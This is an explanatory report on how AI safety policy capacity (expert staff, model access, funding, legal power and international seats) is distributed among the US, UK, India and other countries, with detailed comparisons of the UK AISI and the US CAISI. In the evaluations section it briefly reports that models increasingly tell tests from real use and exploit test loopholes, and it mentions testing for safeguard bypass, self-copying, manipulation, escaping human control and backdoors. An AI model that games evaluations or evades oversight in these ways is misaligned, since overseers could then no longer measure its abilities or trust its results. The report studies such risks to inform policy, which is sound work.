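# The global distribution of AI safety policy capacity between the US, UK, India and other countries

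## What AI safety policy capacity consists of

AI safety policy capacity consists of the resources and powers a country can use to address the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It has five parts: expert staff, access to AI models for testing, money, legal power over the companies that develop the models, and seats in the international bodies that discuss common rules. Some governments fund testing but have no legal power over developers, while others have a law but hardly anyone able to judge whether a company complies with it.

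Most governments took up AI safety after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A year later the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union (EU) signed a declaration on the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) says that companies had usually just briefed officials on those risks until then. At Bletchley the participating companies committed to independent testing. The UK and the US announced government institutes to do this testing, and several other countries followed. Further summits took place in Seoul, Paris and, in 2026, India.

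### Narrow and broad meanings of AI safety

In its narrow sense, AI safety concerns severe harm from frontier models. One worry is misuse, such as using a model to design a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. The broad sense also includes harms from ordinary systems already in use, such as a lending model that turns down women more often than men or a welfare database that misses eligible households.

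Official documents differ in which risks they cover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the scientific review that grew out of the Bletchley summit, sorts risks into malicious use (such as fraud), malfunctions (such as loss of control) and systemic effects (such as job losses). The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2026 edition leaves out to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which a Beijing institute co-led, covers five risk areas, ranging from crime to human extinction. It treats crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing because they already cause substantial harm.

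Critics object that the narrow sense has become the default. Companies that build frontier models publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities would require them to add safeguards. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) found that these frameworks converge on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that only two, from NVIDIA and Cohere, cover discrimination. The paper also used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten research conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Harms that affect society directly were mentioned in 11% of safety papers, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Part of that gap comes from the classification method, which allowed each paper only one class and defined discrimination as an ethics topic.

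*Astra* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers in India, proposes treating a harm as an AI safety risk if a new version of the system could conceivably mitigate it. This test includes caste bias and welfare systems that shut out people who speak only a regional language, but excludes job losses and other society-wide effects. African governments' strategies and public statements focus on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs, as *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) documents, although Morocco has done more than its neighbours to address advanced AI.

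Which countries look capable depends on whether capacity is defined broadly or narrowly. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that about 38 of Africa's 55 countries have data protection laws that cover automated processing. Under a broad definition, these laws provide a partial base of legal authority and experience, though Okolo and Raji consider them insufficient for regulating AI. Under a narrow definition, Africa had almost no capacity. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) reports that, as of August 2025, the continent had no research and policy centre dedicated to AI safety. The UK looks more capable under the narrow definition because its best-known asset is a body that tests frontier models.

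### Evaluations and AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests AI models and studies how to measure their risks. Many go by other names. The UK's AI Safety Institute is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the US one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, cites the renaming and the 2025 Paris summit's switch from "AI Safety" to "AI Action" as signs of how quickly governments' enthusiasm shifted away from safety.

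The institutes' central activity is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers give the model tasks, often with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, and measure how far it gets. AISI's early evaluations tested whether a model could help with cyberattacks, whether it had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, whether it could carry out long sequences of actions on its own, and whether users could bypass its safeguards through prompts. Ideally, someone decides in advance what each result will lead to, for instance that a high score on the biology tasks delays release. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, which makes evaluation harder because testers can miss a dangerous ability.

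The AI safety institutes of the UK, the US and Japan became the model for later ones. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes them as technical government bodies with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They do research, help to write standards and cooperate with their counterparts abroad. They can only request documents and changes from companies, whereas a regulator can legally require them and impose penalties. The EU's AI Office acts as the EU's safety institute and also enforces the EU's AI Act.

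Araujo and colleagues argue that lacking legal power kept the institutes small and quick and spared them political fights. They also report complaints that the institutes neglect fairness and bias, duplicate the work of standards bodies, and are too close to the companies to be impartial. The last problem stems partly from the institutes' design, because an institute that relies on companies to share their models voluntarily has a reason not to offend them.

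### The five parts of capacity

Expert staff can design an evaluation and tell when a company's safety claims do not follow from its data. A ministry without them must accept the developer's claims or rely on another country's tests. These staff are scarce even where institutions exist. The World Internet Conference examined public evidence on 24 countries and found that about two-thirds had relatively stable arrangements for setting standards, but fewer than 40% had them for adversarial testing and safety audits. Such testing and audits depend on specialist teams and sustained investment. Countries that train these specialists may lose them to large companies in richer countries, which pay more and offer better equipment.

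Model access means that a tester can examine a model, sometimes before release or with its safeguards removed. Early access lets a government's findings influence the release. Testing without safeguards shows what a determined misuser might get from the model after defeating them. A government with neither can test only the publicly released version, when harm may already have begun. Organisations in a country can also get access without their government having any say over the terms. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a few undisclosed Indian organisations received Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview through the company's own programme for finding security flaws.

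Money pays for salaries, computing power and grants to outside researchers. Governments with little money tend to set up an office and rely on others for the substantive work. As of 2024, Japan's institute had announced that it would do no research and development, and Araujo and colleagues expected the Canadian and EU bodies to depend on British and American partners because of those partners' funding, talent and access to companies. However, a large budget alone does not let a government compel developers to hand over anything.

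AI safety policy capacity includes the legal power to make a developer submit a model for testing, report an incident or delay a release. Without that power, a company can stop cooperating when it no longer finds it convenient. Even before a law exists, companies that expect one to compel them have a reason to cooperate voluntarily, and Araujo and colleagues think this probably helped the early institutes negotiate access.

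Seats in international forums let a government help write the definitions, test methods and rules that countries without seats later adopt. One such forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes founded in November 2024. In 2024 the United Nations counted seven states that were party to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives and, in Chesterman's summary, "fully a hundred other states" that were party to none.

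The World Internet Conference divides the subject differently, using six dimensions and 22 indicators, including incident reporting and public participation. It warns readers not to treat its sample as a ranking. None of the indicators covers access to unreleased models, so a country could do well on this framework without ever having access to a frontier model before its public release.

### Where the frontier developers are

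OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London but belongs to an American company. Most of the other dominant AI companies are American or Chinese. Chesterman adds that a few firms in a few jurisdictions also control computing power, cloud services and deployment.

A government has the most leverage over companies whose offices, staff and data centres are on its territory. It can also set conditions on what companies based elsewhere sell to its citizens, but they may withdraw the product in response. A company's home government can also decide what leaves the country, as the US did more than once in 2026.

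In June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, on national-security grounds, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to a version of Mythos. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access, while some companies that Anthropic had chosen as early testers, such as Cisco, kept the preview. Two weeks later, Washington let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). After negotiations between Brussels and Anthropic, the European agency was testing Mythos 5 by September (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). The EU already had a binding AI law, but it covers what companies sell in Europe and did not help the EU keep a model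 that Washington had ordered withdrawn.

The UK ran into the same problem that month. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them, "because they're American companies" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It wanted to secure US systems first, according to Deccan Chronicle (2026, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*). This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). In October the Trump administration reversed the request, and developers may again share models with AISI before release, according to The Straits Times (2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*). AISI could not compel the companies to share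 models throughout this period, so its access depended on decisions made in Washington.

Open-weight models are a partial exception. Their developers publish the parameters, so a laboratory in Nairobi or Bengaluru can download and test them without anyone's consent, but only once they are available to everyone else too.

### Influence and the "Global South"

A country's capacity is the means it has to make AI safety policy, whereas its influence is the effect it actually has on what developers or other governments do. India has had influence with little capacity. As host of the 2026 summit, it shifted the agenda towards the impact of AI and the distribution of AI's benefits among nations, but in October 2026 it was still setting up its own AI safety institute.

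In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, tied AI safety to inclusion and institutional readiness "for India and the Global South". "Global South" usually means the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Some authors prefer "Global Majority", which Okolo and Raji define by socioeconomic marginalisation and the treatment of a country's people as ethnic minorities.

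Singapore is hard to classify under either label. It has an AI safety institute, and a definition based on income excludes it because it is rich. But Okolo and Raji name it, along with Japan, among Asia's centres of AI talent in a survey of Global Majority governance. Including Singapore in "the South" can therefore change whether a claim about what the South lacks is true. Including China, which is often placed in the same group, matters even more because China holds 69.7% of the world's AI patents.

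The World Internet Conference groups countries by World Bank income level instead of using labels such as "Global South". The 13 high-income countries it assessed were better prepared overall than the other 11. But only three of the 24 were lower-middle- or low-income, too few to support conclusions about most of the countries usually included in the Global South.

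## Researchers, publications and money, counted by country

The most detailed international figures on AI safety research are counts of published articles. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counted English-language AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024. It attributed 11,829 to the United States, 6,772 to China, 2,588 to Germany, 2,471 to the UK and 2,327 to India. India ranks fifth in the world on this count, almost level with the UK, but much lower on other counts of papers, staff and money.

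### Articles and citations

| Country | Articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Articles in the most-cited tenth | Articles per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 48.1 | 1,643 | 35 |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 35.5 | 916 | 5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 32.3 | 264 | 31 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 37.8 | 313 | 36 |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 13 | 100 | 1.6 |
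| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 39.8 | 209 | 36 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 50.9 | 230 | 44 |

All the figures are ETO's except those in the last column, which divide its article counts by approximate 2024 populations.

ETO defines AI safety broadly, as research on making AI systems do their job in real use while causing as little unintended harm as possible. This includes work on alignment with human intentions, bias, explainability, and robustness to noisy or tampered inputs, so a paper on recognising road signs in fog can count. Public policy research is less likely to count, because it usually aims to change developers' incentives and does not deal directly with how to build a safer system. ETO would probably leave out a proposal for a licensing law, even though the proposal's author has the kind of expertise a ministry needs.

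ETO uses a statistical model to identify the safety research in its article database. According to the database's *Documentation*, staff first read 2,806 titles and abstracts and marked each article as safety research or not. They then wrote 83 rules, most of them keyword matches, used these to label more articles, and trained the model on the result. When tested against staff labels, the model selected 80% of the articles staff had marked as safety research, and 73% of the articles it selected were safety research. Two readers independently marked 256 articles and agreed on 75% of them.

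ETO counts an article once for each country where an author's institution is based, according to its *Documentation*. A paper with authors in Texas and Tokyo adds one to both the American and Japanese totals. A paper by an Indian researcher at Stanford counts toward the American total, so the figures don't show how many Indian specialists have moved abroad. ETO also leaves out articles that have neither an English title nor an English abstract, which understates China's output.

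The US has about five times as many articles as India, and American articles average 48.1 citations each, compared with 13 for Indian articles. That works out to roughly 569,000 citations for the US and 30,000 for India, a ratio of about 19 to one. The UK has 6% more articles than India but about three times as many citations.

Part of this gap comes from the age of the articles. India published almost 16 times as many articles in 2024 as in 2019 (growth of 1,481%), so most of its articles are recent and have had little time to collect citations. If output had risen at a steady yearly rate, 69% of India's articles would date from 2023 and 2024, compared with 40% of American ones. A sudden rise in output therefore lowers a country's average citations per article for a while, even if the quality of its work stays the same.

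Indian safety articles are less likely to be highly cited than American or British ones, and their newness does not fully explain the gap. ETO selects the most-cited tenth of articles separately for each year, so it compares recent articles only with other recent articles. About 14% of American articles and 13% of British ones are in that group, compared with 4% of Indian ones. No Indian organisation appears in ETO's lists of the ten institutions with the most safety articles, the ten with the most highly cited ones, or the ten leading companies. Citations are an imperfect guide to quality, since papers from famous institutions attract more attention.

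The US and the UK each have about 35 articles per million people, and India has under two. The absolute number may matter more for policy, because a government that wants 50 technical advisers needs 50 suitable people whatever the size of its population. In absolute terms, India's pool of authors looks closer to Britain's. How many of those authors would be suitable depends largely on how many work on frontier models, which ETO's broad category does not show.

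Comparisons over time are also unreliable. An earlier edition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, covered 2018 to 2023 and found about 45,000 safety articles, about 2% of all AI research. Authors at American organisations contributed to 30% of them, compared with 21% in the newer data. That is about 13,500 articles, more than the new American total, although the newer period should contain more. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* notes that ETO improved its data on authors' institutions between the two editions, so the apparent American decline may come from that revision.

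*Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) ranks China first, with 9,521 safety papers, followed by the US with 9,319. The UK has 1,772, and India is eighth with 784. Its counts come from a search of a computer-science bibliography using safety keywords and a language model. Privacy and data security is one of its largest categories, whereas ETO excludes most research on privacy-preserving methods. India's total is a third of ETO's figure for the country, so its fifth place in ETO's ranking depends heavily on the choice of database and definition.

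Research on the harms of ordinary AI systems is also concentrated in a few countries. *Whose fairness?* (2026) found 1,145 authors in the US on 389 papers about AI bias. The UK had 79 papers, more than China. The Global South was largely underrepresented among authors and in international collaborations. Counting bias research as safety research therefore does not raise the Global South's position in publication counts by much.

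### People and conference papers

According to an estimate from September 2025, about 600 people worldwide work full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical AI safety work, such as policy, governance and advocacy. The estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The estimator used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites to judge how many staff worked on safety. The resulting lists contain 70 technical and 45 non-technical entries, from Anthropic to individual university groups.

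The lists do not give locations, so the organisations are grouped here by headquarters, most of which are well known. American organisations employ roughly half of the 1,100 workers and British ones about a quarter, counting Google DeepMind as British. Chinese organisations employ about 45 and the EU's AI Office 50. Neither list includes an organisation headquartered in India.

These numbers cover only people employed at organisations known for AI safety, so they leave out others who work on it. A computer scientist who splits the week evenly between safety and improving models is counted only if the estimator listed their group. Several Chinese institutes are missing. The non-technical list includes policy staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none at Anthropic.

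Some entries are also wrong or doubtful. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley is listed with 10 technical workers, but one of its researchers put the figure at about 18. A Cambridge centre is listed with 25 non-technical workers, though perhaps only a quarter of its work concerns the risks of advanced AI. Apart Research, which runs research competitions, is listed twice, once with 10 workers and once with 40. India is absent because the search found no dedicated Indian organisation, so the list does not show how many people in Indian universities and companies do relevant work.

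Conference papers indicate roughly how much research such a staff count misses. A 2026 classification covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) have accepted since 2019, excluding NeurIPS 2026. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract, and labelled 2,328 (4.2%) as safety papers. The classification defines safety more narrowly than ETO does, with separate classes for fairness and for general reliability. The share of safety papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

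Only about 600 of these papers have a confirmed link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had such a link, compared with 16% in 2026 (150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available). Most of the growth has therefore come from researchers outside the dedicated organisations, and the estimate of 600 technical workers probably excludes most of them.

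MATS, a fellowship programme based in Berkeley, led the most papers, with 48, followed by the Montreal institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The classification does not assign papers to countries, so it cannot show how many of the unaffiliated authors work in India or China. It also leaves out workshop papers, preprints and reports, which contain much of the field's work. Only 26 of the 2,328 papers are on policy and governance.

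### Country indexes

The *Global Index for AI Safety* combines several measures into a score out of 100 for each of 40 countries. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and related institutes in Beijing produce it, with money from a national science programme and the city's science commission. They also produce a wider governance index, which started with 14 countries and which Zeng, Lu and colleagues describe in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (2025).

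The safety index has six parts:

- cybersecurity and the number of reported AI incidents
- national AI safety institutions
- laws and technical frameworks
- safety publications and patents
- participation in international initiatives
- plans for preventing existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival

The US scored 76.0 on the index, the UK 74.6 and China 72.7. India ranked 15th with 27.5, but its score was closer to that of South Africa, 24th with 24.9, than to that of the Netherlands, 12th with 40.2. India had taken part in three of the ten international initiatives in the index: the Bletchley and Seoul summit declarations and a public statement on extinction risk from AI. The index's lists of safety institutions, laws and technical frameworks had no Indian entries.

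The score depends much more on whether an institution or law exists than on what it can do. Argentina took part in none of the ten initiatives but finished just ahead of India. It was credited with a safety institution because its security ministry created a unit to use AI against crime. The law listed for the US, a cybersecurity bill from the 2015–2016 Congress, gives officials no power to hold back a dangerous model. Zeng and colleagues note that most of the laws they found concern cybersecurity and information security.

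The existential-risk part favours countries with large AI companies. All 40 governments scored zero for their own plans because the makers recognised none. The remaining 40% of the marks came from grades that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had given to companies. The UK's marks came from Google DeepMind's grade of D.

India's position varies widely across general AI indexes. According to Telecomlive's *India’s AI ambition risks outrunning its readiness*, India places 27th in Oxford Insights' ranking of government readiness for AI but in the top three in a Stanford ranking. The Stanford ranking rewards talent, research output and start-ups, while the Oxford Insights ranking assesses governance and the public sector. Neither measures the ability to test a frontier model. A third index examines the protection of human rights in 135 countries. Its makers report in the Global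 Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* that many countries have adopted AI strategies and laws without the institutions to enforce them.

### Where philanthropic money goes

Private foundations pay for much of the AI safety work outside companies and governments. The largest is Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025), funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists expected 2026 spending for 13 funders. The amounts total about $1.85 billion, but some of the money appears twice because funders also give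 to one another.

No published breakdown shows how much of this money goes to each country. The grant list that Open Philanthropy kept gives each grant's recipient, subject, amount and date, but not its country. Manifund, which runs a platform for small grants, has built a database called Trace that covers $2.8 billion and more than 4,500 grants since 2003. *Announcing Trace* describes searches by organisation and totals by funder and cause, but doesn't mention national totals. Even a complete list of recipients would give only a rough answer, because an organisation in San Francisco can spend its grant on researchers in other countries.

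The largest grants known by name seem to have gone mainly to the US. Coefficient recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research in Berkeley and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, an American organisation that tracks AI progress. It also gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026. Coefficient's biggest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. None of the recipients Coefficient names in its 2026 update is Indian. Manifund warns that Coefficient's public database leaves out some of its largest recent grants, including the one to Resolution, so a country total based on it would be too low by an unknown amount.

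Indian organisations are eligible for some of this money. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, accepted applications from any country, although charities outside the US might face extra checks. Grants typically ranged from $200,000 to $2 million a year. The foundation had already funded large projects in India, including a $33.4 million grant to Evidence Action to expand water chlorination, made when the foundation was called Open Philanthropy.

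More money for AI policy in poorer countries may come from outside AI safety budgets. Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* (2026) invites proposals on what AI will mean for the world's poor, such as a programme to help emerging economies withstand labour market disruption. A grant for such a programme could pay to train officials in AI policy without being counted as AI safety funding.

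Other funders do set geographic limits or priorities:

- The training-data company Mercor has offered $5 million for safety research, but only to applicants in the US and UK.
- Astralis, a British foundation with a Swedish sister organisation, concentrates on Europe and Asia, including China. Its grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub, and it plans to distribute about $100 million in 2026.
- The chipmaker NVIDIA has promised computing power worth $250 million over five years to British research on AI agents.

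The European AI & Society Fund reaches more countries than most funds. Its *Annual report 2025* counts 60 organisations and 14 fellows in 27 countries, but the fund's work focuses more on the power of technology companies and harm to marginalised groups than on frontier risks. By contrast, the *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, lists universities in Maryland, Illinois and Toronto among the grantees.

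The way funders find recipients probably adds to the concentration. Coefficient usually identifies grantees through its own research, Astralis does not accept unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic, a Swiss funder, does not reply to most proposals. These funders are unlikely to support an organisation in Bengaluru that their grant officers have never heard of. Several smaller funders accept open applications. BlueDot's rapid grants, for example, take about 15 minutes to apply for but are limited to $20,000, which is enough for a project but not for a policy institute.

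### Policy staff inside governments

None of these counts fully covers the officials who make AI policy. The 2025 estimate of workers includes roughly 75 people at AISI, 10 at CAISI and 50 at the EU's AI Office, but it leaves out ministries, regulators, parliamentary staff and the diplomats who negotiate international texts. Publication data also miss most officials, because they seldom write research articles and ETO's definition favours technical work over policy. The Beijing index records which governments signed a declaration, but not how many people in each government understood the technical questions behind it.

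Research has little effect on policy unless an official can judge it and explain it to a minister. A country with thousands of authors may have no such official, while a small country may have two or three good ones who can draw on research published elsewhere. These officials are hard to count from outside government because they have general titles such as "policy adviser" and often handle telecommunications or data protection as well as AI. The Indian officials who prepared the 2026 summit, for instance, would appear in these datasets only if they had also published research.

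## The US and UK government bodies that test AI models

AISI in the UK and CAISI in the US do similar work testing AI models, and neither can order a company to hand over a model. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 comparison, reports that AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of CAISI.

The American body has changed its name twice. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI (NIST 2025). By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Most accounts of the body's work use the name CAISI.

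| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023 | 2023 |
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department |
| Yearly funding | £66 million (about $88 million) | $10 million, plus about $5 million a year from a loan in 2025 and 2026 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total |
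| Pay | £65,000 to £145,000 for most offers | Top ordinary civil-service grade ends at about $195,000 |
| Leadership, November 2026 | Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, directors | No permanent head; NIST's director is acting head |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Publications | Research and some test results | Guidance; few test results since June 2026 |
| Main audience | Prime minister, ministers, security agencies | Commerce Department, other agencies and, informally, the White House |

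### Origins and mandates

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. Sunak announced the institute at the Bletchley summit that November.

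The UK's AI Security Institute lists research on cyberattacks, how well safeguards prevent misuse, and whether systems behave as their developers intend. Its staff also study whether a model could copy itself, manipulate people or escape human control, and how society can cope as AI spreads through critical services.

CAISI's mandate is narrower and more commercial. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research. Its evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for backdoors and argues abroad against regulation of American technology that Washington considers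 burdensome. The mandate does not name loss of control, although CAISI's recent guidance on incidents during training suggests that staff can work on related problems.

AISI's place in government may be changing. At the end of November 2026, its website still listed it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But a September letter from a parliamentary committee lists the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, under the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has also given Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

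### What the two governments spend

AISI gives its funding as £66 million per financial year. The New York Times reported £360 million of government money in May 2026 but gave no period. That figure is probably a multi-year total, since it would last about five and a half years at £66 million a year. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, described CAISI's $10 million as about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies roughly £60 million a year.

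HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an additional £120 million in October, again with no stated spending period. That sum would almost triple the institute's annual budget if spent in a single year, or increase it by about a third if spread over five. The same package included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab that will use AI to detect biological threats, with up to £200 million in credits for using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Britain's spending on AI risks therefore now extends beyond AISI, though some of the new work will still use American models.

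AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities, and over £15 million for research grants, which is more than the American institute's whole annual appropriation. It says the grants are meant to speed up breakthroughs "globally", which suggests that researchers abroad could benefit, including those at universities in India or Kenya.

Congress appropriated $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, counts about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which CAISI received across fiscal 2025 and 2026. The $55 million sometimes quoted covers all of NIST's AI work, not just CAISI. The loan period ended with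 fiscal 2026 in September, so without new money CAISI's budget falls back to $10 million.

Proposals to raise the budget differ widely. The president requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. A bill to give CAISI a permanent basis in law would authorise $20 million a year, and the House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. FedScoop reports that he withdrew an amendment for that amount because it was impossible to know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer instead attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that stops committees from raising an agency's funding above a set ceiling, which was then $20 million.

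IFP estimated the cost of each task that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigned to CAISI. For $26 million a year, CAISI could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, but would have little capacity to work with industry or foreign partners. For $84 million a year, it could do all the tasks, including frequent tests of a wider range of models and closer work with the intelligence agencies. The president's request is close to the lower figure, and IFP notes that officials wrote it before Anthropic and OpenAI released models much better at cyberattacks. IFP also calculated that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of government spending that Britain devotes to its institute.

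### Staff, pay and leadership

The New York Times reports that AISI has roughly 100 employees, but AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, and it also has policy, operations and strategy teams. The newspaper's figure may cover only the technical staff, or it may be older.

Most job offers from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its August 2026 job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. Ordinary civil-service pay would not reach that level. At the top level, AISI pays a base salary of £74,605 plus a technical allowance of £70,395. The New York Times reports that many AISI staff have turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

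The British pay ceiling is about $195,000, almost the same as the top salary in the highest ordinary US civil-service grade in Washington in 2025, so headline pay does not explain why AISI has so many more people than CAISI. IFP argues that CAISI would need special hiring powers to pay its senior researchers more. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told Congress in July that CAISI needed resources to bring in talented people for "tours of duty", because they could easily earn more elsewhere.

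AISI can hire foreigners, and an American leads the team that tests safeguards. According to the August advertisement, the institute may be able to take applicants of any nationality. But the post required a security clearance that normally requires five years' residence in the UK. A specialist who moved from Bengaluru to London last year would probably not qualify for such a post, though requirements vary between roles.

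AISI's leaders have close links to the security services and the prime minister. Adam Beaumont, the interim director until 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led governance work at OpenAI and also became the prime minister's AI adviser. To avoid a conflict of interest, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining. AISI has either lost Geoffrey Irving or shares him with another organisation, since its website named him as chief scientist in mid-2026 and he now leads the research organisation Resolution.

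CAISI's leadership has been much less stable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked as a researcher. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

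Despite this turnover, its technical staff are among the strongest in Washington, according to Transformer. The publication names Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, as head of AI safety in July. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, so it is not a neutral observer of calls to expand the field.

### One evaluation, from access to advice

AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is an example of how an evaluation can reach ministers. Anthropic voluntarily gave AISI access to the model, which it had decided not to release publicly because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The New York Times, AISI was the only government organisation outside the US to receive the model for safety testing at the time.

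AISI's cyber team builds simulated networks that a model can try to attack without damaging a real one. One exercise is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Testers learn more from how far and how quickly a model gets than they would from a quiz about cybersecurity. Other staff examine whether a model's safeguards prevent misuse, since a dangerous ability matters less if ordinary users cannot access it.

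A raw test score can overstate or understate a model's ability. According to IFP, evaluators have to experiment with tools and settings to find a model's best performance. They also read hundreds of pages of output to check whether the model solved a problem properly, guessed by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. A team short of staff and computing power may run a standard test once and miss an ability that a better-resourced team would have found.

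AISI shares the problems it finds with the company, whose engineers try to fix them and report back. The company may also describe the findings in its system card, the document that explains how it tested a model before release. The company decides what to change and whether to delay the release.

The findings also go to the government, and sometimes to the public. AISI published its results six days after Anthropic announced Mythos, and found the model substantially better at cyberattacks than any it had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). That same month, two ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that AI could now do work that had required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in computer systems, and that companies had to change their response. In a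 separate letter, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, urged organisations to improve their basic security.

AISI's directors also advise the prime minister directly. On 30 November 2026 they published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The same day, the institute released an introduction to AI systems that help build other AI systems. This *Technical primer* warns that faster progress could leave too little time to measure new abilities and test protections against them.

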